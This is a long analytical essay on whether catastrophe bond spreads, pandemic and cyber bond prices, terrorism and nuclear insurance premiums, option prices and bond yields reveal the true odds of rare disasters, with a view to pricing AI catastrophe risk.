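Some investors adjust the estimate before they add their loading. The fund manager Twelve Capital applies its own view of risk on top of the modeller's, according to Artemis' *Cat bond spreads adequately compensate for hurricane risk*. An outsider sees only the final price, which combines that private view with the loading. Credit ratings aren't an independent check either, because the modelled expected loss is one of their main inputs. Investors tend to avoid risks that lack a credible model. They long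 considered wildfire too hard to model, and Insurance Journal describes their growing willingness to cover it as a key development of 2025.

Another problem is that the sponsor chooses the modeller. In 2011 the modelling firm RMS revised its hurricane model to predict more frequent and more powerful storms. Sponsors of bonds on American hurricanes then switched from RMS to a rival, AIR, according to a trade report quoted by Etzion, Kypraios and Forgues (2019) in *Employing Finance in Pursuit of the Sustainable Development Goals*. AIR's model also allowed for warmer seas, so the switch doesn't prove that sponsors were seeking a low risk estimate, though they had a financial reason to.

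Florida gives the public some defence against bad models. Its Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology requires modellers to document their methods in submissions that run to hundreds of pages, which anyone can download. Three commercial firms and a research centre at Florida International University have submitted models. In 2013 the commission also gave modellers a hypothetical hurricane and asked for their results. It vets the models, not the bond prices, and its documents show how much uncertainty remains in a model that experts have examined closely. These figures come from a 2008 RMS document:

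| Hurricane loss reached on average once in | Estimate | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | $29 billion | $18 billion to $42 billion |
| 100 years | $44 billion | $25 billion to $67 billion |
| 250 years | $72 billion | $35 billion to $119 billion |
| 500 years | $97 billion | $52 billion to $153 billion |
| 1,000 years | $123 billion | $72 billion to $187 billion |

Suppose a bond starts to pay when losses reach $60 billion. The central estimates of the yearly chance of such losses range from 0.4% to 1%. The low ends of the intervals range from 0.1% to 0.2% and the high ends from 1% to 2%, but the prospectus would give investors a single number for that chance.

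### Prices follow the hurricane season

The clearest evidence that bond prices respond to risk comes from the calendar. Herrmann and Hibbeln (2021), in *Seasonality in catastrophe bonds and market-implied catastrophe arrival frequencies*, start from the fact that a hurricane bond is much riskier in July than in December. They adjust its expected loss for the time of year:

current expected loss = yearly expected loss × (share of a year's risk still to come / years left)

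Suppose a bond has a yearly expected loss of 2% and matures on 31 December. AIR's model puts 96.2% of a year's hurricanes after the end of June and 20.4% after the end of September. If nothing has triggered the bond, its current expected loss, annualized over the time left, is therefore 3.8% at the end of June and 1.6% three months later. For a bond with more than a year left, the share of a year's hurricanes expected before maturity can exceed 100%.

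Herrmann and Hibbeln compared this measure with quarterly spreads on 386 bonds between 2002 and 2017. They looked only at how each bond's spread moved around its own average, which removes lasting differences between bonds. The seasonal measure explained 33% of that movement across all the bonds and 47% for bonds that covered a single type of disaster. Spreads on bonds that covered only hurricanes were 3.65 percentage points lower just after the season than just before it. In a smaller set of actual trades from 2015 to early 2017, the measure explained 53% and 62% of the movement, respectively.

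Investors clearly pay attention to the odds, but they need only a calendar and AIR's monthly table to do so. The 47% measures how well the season explains spreads, so it can't be used to judge whether spreads predict hurricanes.

Herrmann and Hibbeln also searched for the monthly distribution of hurricanes that best explained the spreads, and compared it with AIR's.

| Part of the year | AIR's model | Implied by spreads |
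|---|---|---|
| June | 3.6% | 0% |
| July to September | 75.8% | 77.1% |
| October and November | 20.3% | 21.2% |
| December to May | 0.3% | 1.6% |

Together with general market conditions, the implied distribution explained 67.7% of the movement in spreads, compared with 66.4% when AIR's distribution was used instead. This small advantage may mean little, because Herrmann and Hibbeln had fitted the implied distribution to the same spreads.

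The spreads on European wind bonds implied that 37% of the yearly risk fell between July and September, when AIR's table of winter storms shows none. Herrmann and Hibbeln think this is probably because many of these bonds also cover hail and thunderstorms. The spreads reflected a risk that the table left out, but investors could have learned about it from the bonds' terms.

This method can recover only how the risk is spread over the year. It takes the yearly expected loss from the modelling firm, so it gives no independent estimate of the yearly chance of a disaster. If the firm had put every bond's expected loss at half its true value, the method would return the same monthly percentages and the estimated multiple would double.

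Prices may also be slow to reflect news because these bonds rarely trade. In 38% of Tomunen's quarterly observations, the bond hadn't traded. Herrmann and Hibbeln (2020), in *Trading and Liquidity in the Catastrophe Bond Market*, examined 9,393 trades from 2015 to 2019 and found less frequent trading during the hurricane season, when most of the news arrives. Many studies therefore use dealers' quotes, which may not correspond to any actual trade.

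### Using spreads to forecast disasters

A more direct test is to add spreads to an existing forecast and see whether it improves. Chang, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Catastrophe bond spread and hurricane arrival frequency*, did this with the spreads on newly issued bonds from June 1997 to March 2013. They started with a forecast of hurricane numbers based on two Atlantic climate patterns and the rate of change in carbon dioxide. Adding the spreads reduced the forecast's errors by about 3% in an out-of-sample test.

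Chang and colleagues were right to test whether prices add to public information, but they compared spreads with climate data and not with the modelling firms' estimates. Because spreads largely follow modelled expected losses, the 3% could have come from those estimates. A forecast of how many hurricanes will form is also of limited use to a bondholder, who needs to know whether one will hit a stretch of coast with expensive property.

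The book chapter *Do CAT Bond Yields Predict Future Catastrophic Events?* reports more encouraging results. It compares the average spread in each of 743 weeks, from October 2010 to December 2024, with later losses from American weather disasters that cost at least $1 billion. There were 239 such disasters, and 524 of the weeks had none. When the spread was one percentage point higher, losses two weeks later were $1.62 billion higher, after adjusting for financial conditions, current losses and the time of year. The relationship was statistically significant at the 5% level one and two weeks ahead, weaker at three, five and six weeks, and not significant at longer horizons of up to a year.

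The $1.62 billion overstates the effect. The chapter uses a Tobit regression, a method for data with many zeros, and its coefficient measures the effect on a hidden variable that can fall below zero. Since only about 29% of weeks had any losses, the effect on average losses is closer to $0.5 billion.

The apparent link between spreads and losses may also be partly seasonal. The regression represents the time of year with the week number, from 1 to 52, and assumes that its effect on losses is linear, which can't describe a hurricane season that peaks in September. Herrmann and Hibbeln found that spreads rise before the season, so spreads could appear to predict losses because both follow the calendar. The data included the modelled expected loss for every week, but the regression leaves it out, so it can't show whether spreads add anything to the model's forecast. An insurer that sets premiums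 once a year also needs a forecast that works for longer than six weeks.

### Prices can double while the modelled risk barely changes

Beer and Braun found that the modeller's estimate explains much of how bonds are priced. In *Market-Consistent Valuation of Natural Catastrophe Risk* (2022), they convert quoted prices into implied yearly rates of disaster. Ignoring interest, an all-or-nothing one-year bond with the same price as Cumulus Re ($93 for each $100 repaid) would have an implied rate of −ln(0.93), or 7.3% a year, which includes the loading. They show that the time left on the bond and the modelled chance of a first loss can explain these rates. This helps a fund value a bond that seldom trades, because the fund can look up the usual rate for similar bonds.

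The best evidence that investors sometimes disagree with the models comes from bond prices after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Gürtler, Hibbeln and Winkelvos (2016), in *The Impact of the Financial Crisis and Natural Catastrophes on CAT Bonds*, studied prices from 2002 to 2012 and found that spreads on hurricane bonds rose after Katrina, mainly because investors demanded a higher multiple of the modelled expected loss. They conclude that investors had stopped trusting the models. Later changes to the models give some support to that distrust. Etzion and colleagues cite a market report saying that all three main modelling firms extensively revised their models in 2006, adding short-term probabilities alongside the long-term ones and letting investors choose between them.

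But Katrina may have left investors with less money to risk, which would also have raised spreads, so a higher multiple doesn't necessarily mean distrust.

Gürtler and colleagues also found that catastrophe bond spreads became more closely tied to corporate bond spreads during the financial crisis, although a banking crisis doesn't make hurricanes more likely. This was partly a reaction to a real danger. Four catastrophe bonds defaulted in 2008 after the bank Lehman Brothers failed, because one of its subsidiaries had guaranteed the returns on their collateral. The bonds' prices had included the risk of a bank failure as well as the risk of a disaster.

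Tomunen attributes much of the movement in prices to how much money specialist funds have. In his model, the extra return for each unit of risk is proportional to the size of the market divided by the funds' assets. If those assets double and the market stays the same size, the extra return halves, regardless of the weather. Extra returns jumped after the disasters of 2005 and 2008 but hardly reacted to the record losses of 2017, when funds quickly raised new money. The jumps were bigger than his model predicts, so capital probably isn't the whole explanation, and distrust of catastrophe models may account for some of the rest.

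The rise in catastrophe bond yields in the early months of COVID-19 is a rare case in which a price rise can be split into its parts. Infections threatened to slow repairs and claims handling after a hurricane, which could increase insured losses. John Seo of the fund manager Fermat Capital said investors wanted an extra 0.5 to 1 percentage point for this risk, but Fortune (2020) reported that yields had risen by well over that amount.

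The largest swing came in 2022. A strong dollar reduced the dollar value of some funds' assets, and they sold bonds to keep enough cash, according to Swiss Re's *ILS Market Insights* (2023). Spreads were already rising when Hurricane Ian struck Florida that September. The insurance broker Aon said the fall in bond prices after the storm was "clearly much larger than the potential principal losses alone", according to Intelligent Insurer's *Early ILS issuers post-Ian laying tracks for robust market from Q2*. By early 2023 the average spread had reached about 11%. Bonanza Re, a bond sponsored by the insurer Progressive, sold at a multiple of 8.5, compared with 2.8 for a similar deal in 2022, according to Insurance Insider ILS's *Cat bond pricing comes off the top in Q1*.

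Modelled risk had hardly changed. Artemis' *Catastrophe bond spreads hit all-time-high in 2023* (2023) noted that the average expected loss of new bonds had not risen. The market-wide average never exceeded 2.47% between 2010 and 2024 in the book chapter's weekly data.

By late March 2026, the average spread had fallen to 5.34%, a multiple of 2.29 times the expected loss of 2.33%, according to Artemis' *Cat bond prices drop 20%+ YoY, investors willing to support riskier tranches* (2026). Assuming the same multiple for the 11% spread of early 2023 would imply an expected loss of 4.8%, almost twice the highest average in the weekly data.

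Investors may have raised their estimates of hurricane risk after Ian, as they perhaps did after Katrina. But that can't explain why they also marked down bonds that no recent disaster had affected, as Twelve Capital reported in Intelligent Insurer's *ILS market yet to catch up on post-Ian cat bond mispricing*. It also doesn't fit the speed of the recovery. Intelligent Insurer's *Cat bond flurry toys with record in Q2 even as spreads tighten* (2023) reports that prices for new bonds tied to industry-wide losses fell by roughly 40% in the first half of 2023, and no finding in those months had shown that hurricanes were 40% less likely. New money is a better explanation, and Artemis gives it as the main reason for the low spreads of 2026.

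These cycles are fairly regular in length. Lane Financial, a consultancy that has tracked the market for decades, points out that periods of low prices lasted about four years after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and again after Japan's 2011 earthquake, while periods of high prices usually last two or three (Artemis' *Catastrophe bond market expected total return just 6% for 2026* (2026)). An analyst could therefore predict a good deal about next year's spreads without forecasting the weather.

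Even the current average price is somewhat uncertain. The investment manager Euler ILS Partners put the average spread at 5.86% at the end of March 2026, half a percentage point above the figure Artemis had reported for a few days earlier. By the end of June it was 5.98%, with an expected loss of 2.31%, according to Artemis' *Cat bond yields indicate pricing normalisation rather than a structural shift* (2026).

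The average expected loss can rise because sponsors sell different risks, even if storms are no more likely than before. When spreads fell in early 2026, funds bought riskier bonds to keep their returns up, and about 18% of the new bonds by value covered losses expected more often than once every 25 years.

### Actual losses are lower than modelled losses, so far

Comparing bonds' actual losses with their modelled losses should show whether the modellers or the investors judged the risk more accurately. Tomunen made this comparison for a hypothetical $1,000 spread equally across bonds that each covered one type of disaster, from 2003 to mid-2019. The models implied total losses of $198, and actual losses were $168. If the models were right on average, losses of $168 or less would occur about 44% of the time, so the result gives no reason to reject them.

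Tomunen then tested whether the spreads might equal the true expected losses, which would mean the models' estimates were far too low. If so, the chance of losses of $168 or less would have been only 2.4%. This is strong evidence against reading a spread as an expected loss. His method assumed that all bonds on the same type of disaster in the same region take losses together, which exaggerates the role of luck and makes this conclusion harder to reach.

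Lane Financial found a larger gap over 23 years of data. The models implied $7.7 billion in losses, but the market lost $4.958 billion, about 36% less, according to Artemis' *Cat bond performance ahead of expectations, as losses continue to lag*. Lane Financial suggests that the models may be too cautious, that its own method or the market may be wrong, or that investors have been lucky.

Its figure for actual losses also includes falls in the market value of damaged bonds. In 2023 the running total fell for the first time Lane Financial could remember, because bonds that had been marked down after Hurricane Ian regained value. Tomunen likewise had to estimate some losses from 2017 and 2018 partly from market prices, so the loss data that researchers use to check prices is not fully independent of them.

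Etzion and colleagues are much harsher about the models and conclude that they predict no better than guesswork. Of 546 bonds with a stated chance of a first loss, natural disasters triggered only six. To judge the forecasts, they used the Brier score in a version that measures skill:

skill = 1 − (models' Brier score / Brier score from always forecasting the average rate)

A positive skill score means that the models beat a forecast that always uses the average rate. Etzion and colleagues report −0.11, but they got it by dividing a rounded 0.01 by 0.009. Six out of 546 is 1.1%, not 0.9%, and always forecasting 1.1% would score 0.0109, which changes the skill score to +0.08. Because the rounded 0.01 could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015, the true skill score could be anywhere from about −0.4 to +0.5. The comparison also unfairly favors the average rate, because nobody knew that rate in advance.

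The study's simpler finding, that the models predicted more triggers than occurred, is more convincing. The study compared each bond's yearly trigger probability with whether it triggered at any time in its life, typically about three years, so the models probably overestimated the risk by more than the comparison shows.

Six triggers are still very little evidence, and they came from only four sources: a European windstorm in 1999, Katrina, Japan's 2011 earthquake, and severe thunderstorms in 2011. Two bonds that pay after the same hurricane provide little more evidence about the odds than one does. If four independent disasters occur in a given period, the usual 95% confidence interval for the long-run average number per period is 1.1 to 10.2. That record would be consistent with a model that predicted two disasters and with one that predicted nine.

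Selling more bonds doesn't help researchers test the models much, because most of the market depends on the same few months of weather each year. American hurricanes account for around 75% of its exposure, according to Euler ILS Partners. Tomunen calculated that even if the models were exactly right, researchers would need another 289 years of data to rule out, at the 10% significance level, an error of more than half a percentage point in either direction.

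For a bond with a modelled expected loss of 1%, an error of that size would mean the true figure is 0.5% or 1.5%. Investors who demanded an extra half point because they distrusted the model might be right, but neither they nor anyone reading their prices could prove it in their lifetimes.

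## Evidence from pandemic, cyber, terrorism and nuclear cover

Insurers and investors who cover pandemics, cyberattacks, terrorism and nuclear accidents have far less data than hurricane modellers, who can draw on more than a century of storm records. These risks are also more like an AI catastrophe than hurricanes are, because human decisions affect how often they happen and how severe they are, and one event can hit thousands of policyholders at once. The prices of this cover show how a market behaves when it has no model or has one that nobody fully trusts.

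### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

In June 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of bonds to raise emergency money for poor countries in a pandemic. It transferred another $105 million of pandemic risk through swaps, which are private contracts with a similar effect. Japan and Germany paid the premiums. The safer Class A bonds ($225 million) covered flu and coronaviruses. The riskier Class B bonds ($95 million) covered coronaviruses, Ebola and related viruses, and three other diseases (World Bank, 2017).

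The modelling firm AIR supplied the only risk estimate. For Class B it put the chance of any loss at 9.44% and the expected loss at 7.74%, according to Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*. The sellers first suggested a return of 12.25% to 13%, but investors ordered several times the amount on offer and the return fell to 11.5%.

The World Bank's own terms give a different figure, 11.1% above LIBOR, then the standard interest rate for loans between banks. Both figures are probably right, because a World Bank catastrophe bond pays investors one margin for lending to the bank and another for bearing the disaster risk. The World Bank (2026) lists the two separately for its latest Jamaican hurricane bond, at 0.12% and 6.75%. In 2017 the bank could probably borrow at about 0.4 points below LIBOR, so a risk margin of 11.5% would mean a coupon of LIBOR plus 11.1%. Class A has the same gap, with a coupon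 of 6.5% above LIBOR and a risk margin of 6.9% in Artemis' *World Bank adds $105m of pandemic swaps* (2017). So 11.5% is the number to compare with the expected loss, and the multiple was about 1.5.

That is a remarkably low multiple for the first bond of its kind. *Pandemic bonds in coronavirus times*, from the Swiss business school IMD, argued that pricing such bonds would give the world "an unbiased probability of a pandemic outbreak", and that this information was already available in 2017. But most of the 11.5% was AIR's estimate, with 3.8 points added. The price also combined five groups of diseases, so nobody could have worked out the chance of a coronavirus pandemic from it. And it reflected the chance that an outbreak would meet the terms of a 386-page prospectus, which turned out to differ from the chance of a deadly epidemic.

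### Ebola doesn't count, then COVID-19 does

The Government Actuary's Department's *Pandemic bonds* (2021) lists the conditions a coronavirus outbreak had to meet before Class B investors lost any money: at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began, at least 250 deaths in developing countries, at least 20 deaths in each of two countries, laboratory confirmation of a fifth of the cases, and an accelerating number of cases in developing countries. AIR, which had estimated the risk, also judged whether an outbreak met them.

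Ebola returned to the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and killed almost 2,300 people. By December 2018 the death toll was high enough for the Class B bonds to pay out 30% of their principal, but the contract also required 20 deaths in a second country. Uganda recorded only a few, so the bonds paid nothing. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, points out that more people may have died in Uganda than were recorded. A separate pot of donor money, spent at a committee's discretion, provided $61.4 million instead, according to Tacheva, Brown and colleagues (2025) in *The devil's in the detail*.

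Class B bonds fell as low as 40 cents on the dollar during the outbreak, according to Claims Journal's *Catastrophe Bonds Signal Coronavirus Nearing Pandemic Status* (2020), and then partly recovered. Investors had feared a payout, but the epidemic did not lead to one.

COVID-19 offers a better test of whether prices contain early information, because the case counts and the prices both have dates.

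| Date in 2020 | What the public knew | Class B price, in cents per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | 14,557 cases and 305 deaths, nearly all in China | About 70, unchanged |
| 17 February | 51,857 cases and 1,669 deaths | Average bid about 45, some dealers still near 70 |
| 27 February | Iran reports 26 deaths, enough for the second-country condition | 60 to 70, according to holders |
| 2 March | The virus is spreading in several countries | Bids as low as 5 |
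| 16 April | AIR ruled a week earlier that growth was too slow for a payout | Slightly above 10 |

The price of the World Bank's pandemic cat bond did not fall clearly until after case counts had risen. Artemis' *No coronavirus price response from World Bank’s pandemic cat bond yet* reported no reaction at the start of February, although the outbreak had already passed the 250-death threshold. Class B was trading at 70 cents on the dollar because of Ebola, and Artemis thought that discount might already include some concern about the new virus. Artemis' *Pandemic cat bond secondary price reacts as coronavirus cases rise* later reported a clear fall, but by then the number of confirmed cases had more than tripled.

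Even then, the price was unclear, because the bonds did not trade on an exchange and only a handful of dealers quoted prices. *World Bank pandemic bond under pressure as coronavirus spreads* reported one broker offering them at 45 cents on the dollar and another at 62.5. If we ignore interest and assume investors would lose everything in a payout, those quotes imply payout probabilities of 55% and 37.5%.

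A coronavirus could cost Class A investors at most 16.67% of their principal, so the bonds should have been worth at least 83 cents on the dollar unless a flu pandemic also occurred. In early March, some dealers bid 75 to 80 cents. Read as forecasts, those bids imply an impossible payout probability of 120% to 150%. Perhaps dealers didn't want to buy an obscure bond while other markets were falling.

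The prices were much more accurate in April. AIR ruled on the 9th that the bonds had not triggered, because cases in the relevant countries were not yet accelerating. Insurance Journal (2020) reported a week later that prices had barely changed, with Class B slightly above 10 cents and Class A down about 15%. Class B stood to lose everything and Class A 16.67%, so both prices imply about a 90% probability of a payout. On 17 April AIR ruled that case growth had turned positive, and the bonds paid out. Investors had been right to expect a payout despite the first ruling, but by then they were forecasting one contractual condition a few days ahead, using publicly available data.

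### What the cover cost

The bonds and swaps together paid $195.84 million to 64 countries, the most the contracts allowed for a coronavirus. The growth condition was not met until the end of March, when the eligible countries had less than 1% of the world's reported cases. The payout was small compared with the $160 billion the World Bank planned to spend on its response.

The Center for Global Development puts the cost of the cover at around $36 million a year. Applying the bond prices to the swaps gives the same total, and AIR's expected losses imply average payouts of about $21 million a year. The donors therefore paid roughly $1.70 for each dollar of expected payout. The think tank mainly objects that the World Bank could easily have borne this risk itself, since its lending normally changes by more than $430 million from one year to the next. A large payout in the third year doesn't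 settle whether the price was fair, because that depends on how likely payouts were when the cover was bought.

Olga Jonas, an economist who spent more than three decades at the World Bank, argued in *Nature* that attracting investors to the bank's pandemic bonds had meant making a payout less likely, as GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet* reports. Investors had seemingly charged little for the risk that a pandemic would hit shares at the same time. Alloway (2020), in *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped*, reports that investors had expected the bonds to offset losses elsewhere, but the writedown added to those losses. One fund that had bought the bonds said it would probably have invested again if a new series excluded COVID-19. The World Bank cancelled its plans for a second issue.

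### Did cyber risk fall, or did capital get cheaper?

Investors treated cyber catastrophe bonds very differently. Beazley's 2024 bonds had multiples of 10.5 to 11.3, according to AM Best in Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*, while its next series, sold in late 2025, had multiples of 5.1 to 8.5. The multiple for Chubb, another insurer, fell from 6.7 to 5.4, even though AM Best would have expected its second bond to cost more because it covers a year's combined losses.

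A drop in risk doesn't seem to explain this. Modelled expected losses on Beazley's bonds rose, and the ordinary cyber insurance market doesn't look any safer. S&P Global's *Soft Market, Hard Reality* describes falling premium rates alongside a rising threat. Reinsurance News, citing AM Best, reports that claims rose from 48.7% to 53% of premiums in a year. That increase is weaker evidence than it looks, because an 8% fall in premiums would have produced it even if claims hadn't changed. Still, none of this evidence suggests that risk fell by a third or more.

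The popular explanation for the fall is that these bonds are no longer new. Gallagher Securities, which arranges them, says the "innovation premium" has disappeared. AM Best thinks some of it remains, and that better disclosure by Beazley and Chubb may account for part of the fall.

But the whole catastrophe bond market became cheaper over the same period. Dividing Beazley's average spread by its average expected loss gives a multiple of 10.7 in 2024 and 6.4 in late 2025, a fall of 40%. (Artemis averages the individual multiples and gets 36%.) For all new catastrophe bonds, Artemis' *Q1 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) gives an average multiple of 4.1 in the first quarter of 2024. Artemis also reported an average of 2.44 for the last quarter of 2025, again a fall of 40%. Beazley's multiple was about 2.6 times the market average in both periods.

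On this measure, the extra charge for cyber risk didn't shrink, and cheaper capital explains the entire fall. The match is partly luck, since Beazley sold only a few bonds, at different points in 2024. The answer also depends on whether novelty adds a proportion to the spread or a fixed number of points. Measured in points, Beazley's spread above expected loss fell by 3.7, compared with 2.4 for the market, which leaves a little over one point for novelty, disclosure and anything else specific to cyber. Either way, the supply of capital explains most of the drop, so it would be wrong to credit all of it to investors' growing understanding of cyberattacks.

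### Two unfamiliar risks at very different prices

Experiments with actuaries suggest that insurers charge more when they don't know the odds. The bonds show no sign of a standard surcharge that an analyst could subtract from the price.

| Bond | Modelled expected loss | Spread | Points above expected loss | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank pandemic, Class A (2017) | 3.57% | 6.9% | 3.3 | 1.9 |
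| World Bank pandemic, Class B (2017) | 7.74% | 11.5% | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Beazley cyber, average (2024) | 1.15% | 12.25% | 11.1 | 10.7 |
| Beazley cyber, average (late 2025) | 1.39% | 8.83% | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| Integrity Re III hurricane, Class D (2026) | 11.96% | 33% | 21 | 2.8 |

Some of the difference in multiples is arithmetic. Adding four points to an expected loss of 8% gives a multiple of 1.5, while adding four points to 1% gives a multiple of 5. The column of points above expected loss avoids this problem, and the gap remains. If investors had feared that both models were wrong by the same number of points, they should have added about the same margin to each bond. If they had feared that both were wrong by the same factor, they should have added more points to Class B, because doubling an expected loss of 7.74% adds far more points than doubling one of 1.15%. They added about a third as many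 points to Class B as to the other bond.

Pandemics were hardly easier to model than cyberattacks. The Center for Global Development notes that they depend heavily on how people behave, and that early models of the coronavirus gave vastly different results. The mix of buyers is a likelier reason. Pension funds, which can accept a lower return than specialist funds, bought 42% of Class B but only 14% of Class A. Some investors may also have liked the cause, or the World Bank's name on the bond. The two sets of bonds also came to market seven years apart, and the price of catastrophe risk in general can double in less time.

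The hurricane bond in the last row suggests that a high price doesn't always mean the risk is poorly understood. Modellers understand storms in the southeastern United States about as well as they understand any catastrophe, and cover was cheap in 2026. Investors still wanted 21 points above the expected loss, probably because they already own so much hurricane risk.

### Terrorism insurers add up what one bomb could destroy

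Terrorism insurers have built their main method around this worry about losses piling up. Unlike a hurricane, an attacker can look for the least protected city and will change plans if guards appear at the first target, so past attacks are a poor guide to the next one. Modelling firms offer estimates of attack frequency based largely on expert judgement, but an insurer can use its own records to work out how much it would have to pay if a large bomb went off at a particular spot.

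Suppose an insurer covers 40 office buildings worth $50 million each, and each has a 0.01% chance of destruction in a terrorist attack this year. The expected loss is $200,000 whether the buildings are scattered across a country or all stand within 250 metres of one another. But a single bomb would cost the insurer $50 million if the buildings are scattered and could cost $2 billion if they are clustered. An insurer that can afford to lose $500 million would take all the scattered buildings but only ten of the clustered ones. Doubling the chance of an attack would add $200,000 to the expected loss and wouldn't change how many buildings the insurer could safely cover.

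The price of insuring the eleventh building in a cluster then depends mostly on how much capacity insurers have left for that area. A landlord in a crowded financial district might pay several times as much as one in a suburb with the same odds of an attack, or might not find cover at all.

In the United States, the federal backstop makes the price even less informative. The government pays 80% of an insurer's losses above its deductible, so for an insurer that already covers all 40 clustered buildings, a forty-first could add $50 million to the damage but only $10 million to the insurer's own loss. Like the insurers, the Treasury asks only what an attack would cost in its yearly data call.

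Bond investors can't count buildings in this way, because they buy a share of someone else's losses. In March 2026, Pool Re, Britain's government-backed terrorism reinsurer, raised $134.5 million from them through a terrorism bond, about 2% of the catastrophe bonds sold that quarter. Investors can still limit their losses by keeping their stakes small. A $2 billion fund that puts $5 million into the bond can lose at most 0.25% of its assets on it, and a bomb in London would coincide with a Florida hurricane only by chance. The fund can therefore invest with only a rough estimate of the odds of an attack, so a successful sale doesn't show that anyone estimated them precisely.

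### Working backwards from nuclear premiums

Private insurers cover the first $500 million of damage from an American nuclear reactor accident, and the law limits the industry's total liability to about $16.3 billion. Economists have tried to use the premium for the privately insured damage to put a value on the damage that nobody covers. AI regulators may face the same problem.

In 1990, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell made the best-known attempt to measure the subsidy from the legal limit on liability. They used private insurance premiums to infer how insurers thought accident losses were distributed, then extended that distribution beyond the limit. They estimated the subsidy at about $22 million a year per reactor under the rules Congress adopted in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million, roughly a tenth of the earlier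 estimate.

A simple example shows how such gaps arise. Suppose everyone agrees, from the premium, that a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident costing more than $500 million. A common assumption about larger accidents is that the yearly chance of damage above x billion dollars is

P(x) = 0.0001 × (0.5 / x)ᵃ

where a higher a means that large losses become rare more quickly. Adding up P(x) from $16.3 billion to, say, $500 billion gives the expected damage above the legal limit.

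| Value of a | How much rarer is damage ten times larger? | Yearly chance of passing $16.3 billion | Expected damage above the limit, per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 3 times | 1 in 57,000 | $2.6 million |
| 1 | 10 times | 1 in 326,000 | $171,000 |
| 2 | 100 times | 1 in 10.6 million | $1,500 |

The highest estimate is about 1,700 times the lowest, yet all three fit the same premium. Because the cover stops at $500 million, we can't tell from its price which value of a is right. The premium also contains a loading, but this is a minor problem by comparison, since correcting for it would only halve each estimate in the last column if half the premium were loading.

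American accident records don't supply the missing evidence either, because even the payments for Three Mile Island were far below the point where the estimates start to diverge. Anyone who values the uninsured part therefore starts from the premium but relies mostly on an engineering study or an assumption about the curve.

### If the odds doubled tomorrow

One test of these prices is whether they would change if the true risk doubled before anyone noticed. The World Bank's bonds would probably have kept their price until AIR or the WHO published something new, as they did in early February 2020. Cyber bonds might even have become cheaper, because more money was flowing into the market. A terrorism insurer would quote the same premium until it reached its exposure limit for the district, and a nuclear insurer would notice only if the extra accidents caused losses within its $500 million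 layer.

The pandemic bond prices of mid-April 2020 came closest to a usable forecast. Two classes of bond with very different possible losses both implied a 90% chance of a payout. Investors had daily public data and a written formula, and they needed to look only a few days ahead. The price of an AI bond might forecast as well in the middle of an outage if the hours of downtime were public. Anyone pricing the bond a year earlier would be in the position of the pandemic bond investors in 2017, who had one firm's model and nothing to check it against.

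## What yields, shares and event contracts say about AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe would change the prices of government bonds, shares and options, so finding a price that responds to one doesn't require designing an AI catastrophe bond. Investors already trade these assets in huge volumes, which avoids the thin trading that made the pandemic bonds' prices hard to interpret. However, none of these assets pays out specifically because AI caused harm.

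### Crash odds from index options

A put option gives its owner the right to sell something at a fixed price, so a put on a share index pays when the index falls below that price. Two puts together make a bet on a crash. Suppose an index stands at 100, a one-year put at 70 costs $1.45, and a one-year put at 69 costs $1.40. Someone who buys the first and sells the second pays 5 cents and gets $1 if the index ends the year at 69 or lower, and nothing if it ends at 70 or higher. Ignoring interest, the price-implied probability of a crash of about 30% or more is 5%. Other pairs of puts give prices for other sizes of crash, without a modelling firm.

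Like an insurance premium, this price includes a payment for bearing risk. To subtract that payment, an analyst has to know how much poorer people would be after the crash, and can't learn that from the options.

David Backus, Mikhail Chernov and Ian Martin studied this problem in *Disasters Implied by Equity Index Options* (2011). The United States has had few economic disasters, so economists estimate their frequency from the records of many countries. Robert Barro used twentieth-century data to put the chance of a fall in output of 15% or more at about 1.7% a year. Backus and his co-authors used a standard model of preferences to connect US option prices with consumption, and found that options implied smaller probabilities of extreme outcomes than the international record did.

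That gap is unexpected because buyers of crash protection have usually paid more than they got back, so uncorrected option prices tend to exaggerate the danger. After the correction, the prices implied fewer disasters than the historical record would suggest. Investors may have thought the modern United States safer than countries that fought two world wars on their own soil, or the correction may have been too large. Option prices alone can't show which explanation is right, even in the best-studied market for rare losses.

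The right correction also changes over time. *Option-Implied Signals and Crash Risk* (2026) cites a 2009 finding by Bollerslev and colleagues that the gap between the variance implied by options and a forecast of actual variance predicts share returns up to a quarter ahead. This suggests that investors demand more for bearing risk at some times than at others.

A put pays out after a crash of any cause, so a rise in its price after an AI accident would be as ambiguous as a fall in an AI company's shares. Most index options also expire within a few years, so they are of little use for forecasts about 2050 or 2100.

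### Why extinction and abundance should both raise interest rates

Government bonds last much longer than options. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, used them to ask whether investors expected transformative AI. (The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors know.) Their argument starts from a household that can spend a dollar now or save it. A simple version of the savings equation is

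r ≈ ρ + h + γg

where r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is impatience, h is the yearly chance of extinction and g is the expected growth of consumption. γ here measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer.

If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, g is 1.5% and h is zero, the real interest rate is 2.5%. People who expect consumption to grow by 10% a year have less reason to save, so the rate has to rise to 11% to persuade them to save. Fear of extinction has the same effect, and each percentage point of h adds a point to the rate.

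Chow and his co-authors noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low in early 2023. They concluded that investors either thought transformative AI was unlikely within that time or were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive. If markets are efficient, bond yields would already provide a forecast of extinction and explosive growth combined.

The first difficulty is the word "combined". At a yield of 2.5%, a bond that pays $1 after inflation in 30 years costs about 48 cents today. The table shows the bond's yield if investors think there is a 20% chance that the world will have changed drastically by then.

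| What investors give a 20% chance | Value of an extra dollar, compared with normal | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Nothing | 3.27% |
| Abundance, with everyone 20 times richer | One twentieth | 3.22% |
| A catastrophe that people survive, with consumption down by two thirds | Three times | 1.36% |
| Extinction (13.3%) or the survivable catastrophe (6.7%) | Nothing or three times | 2.50% |

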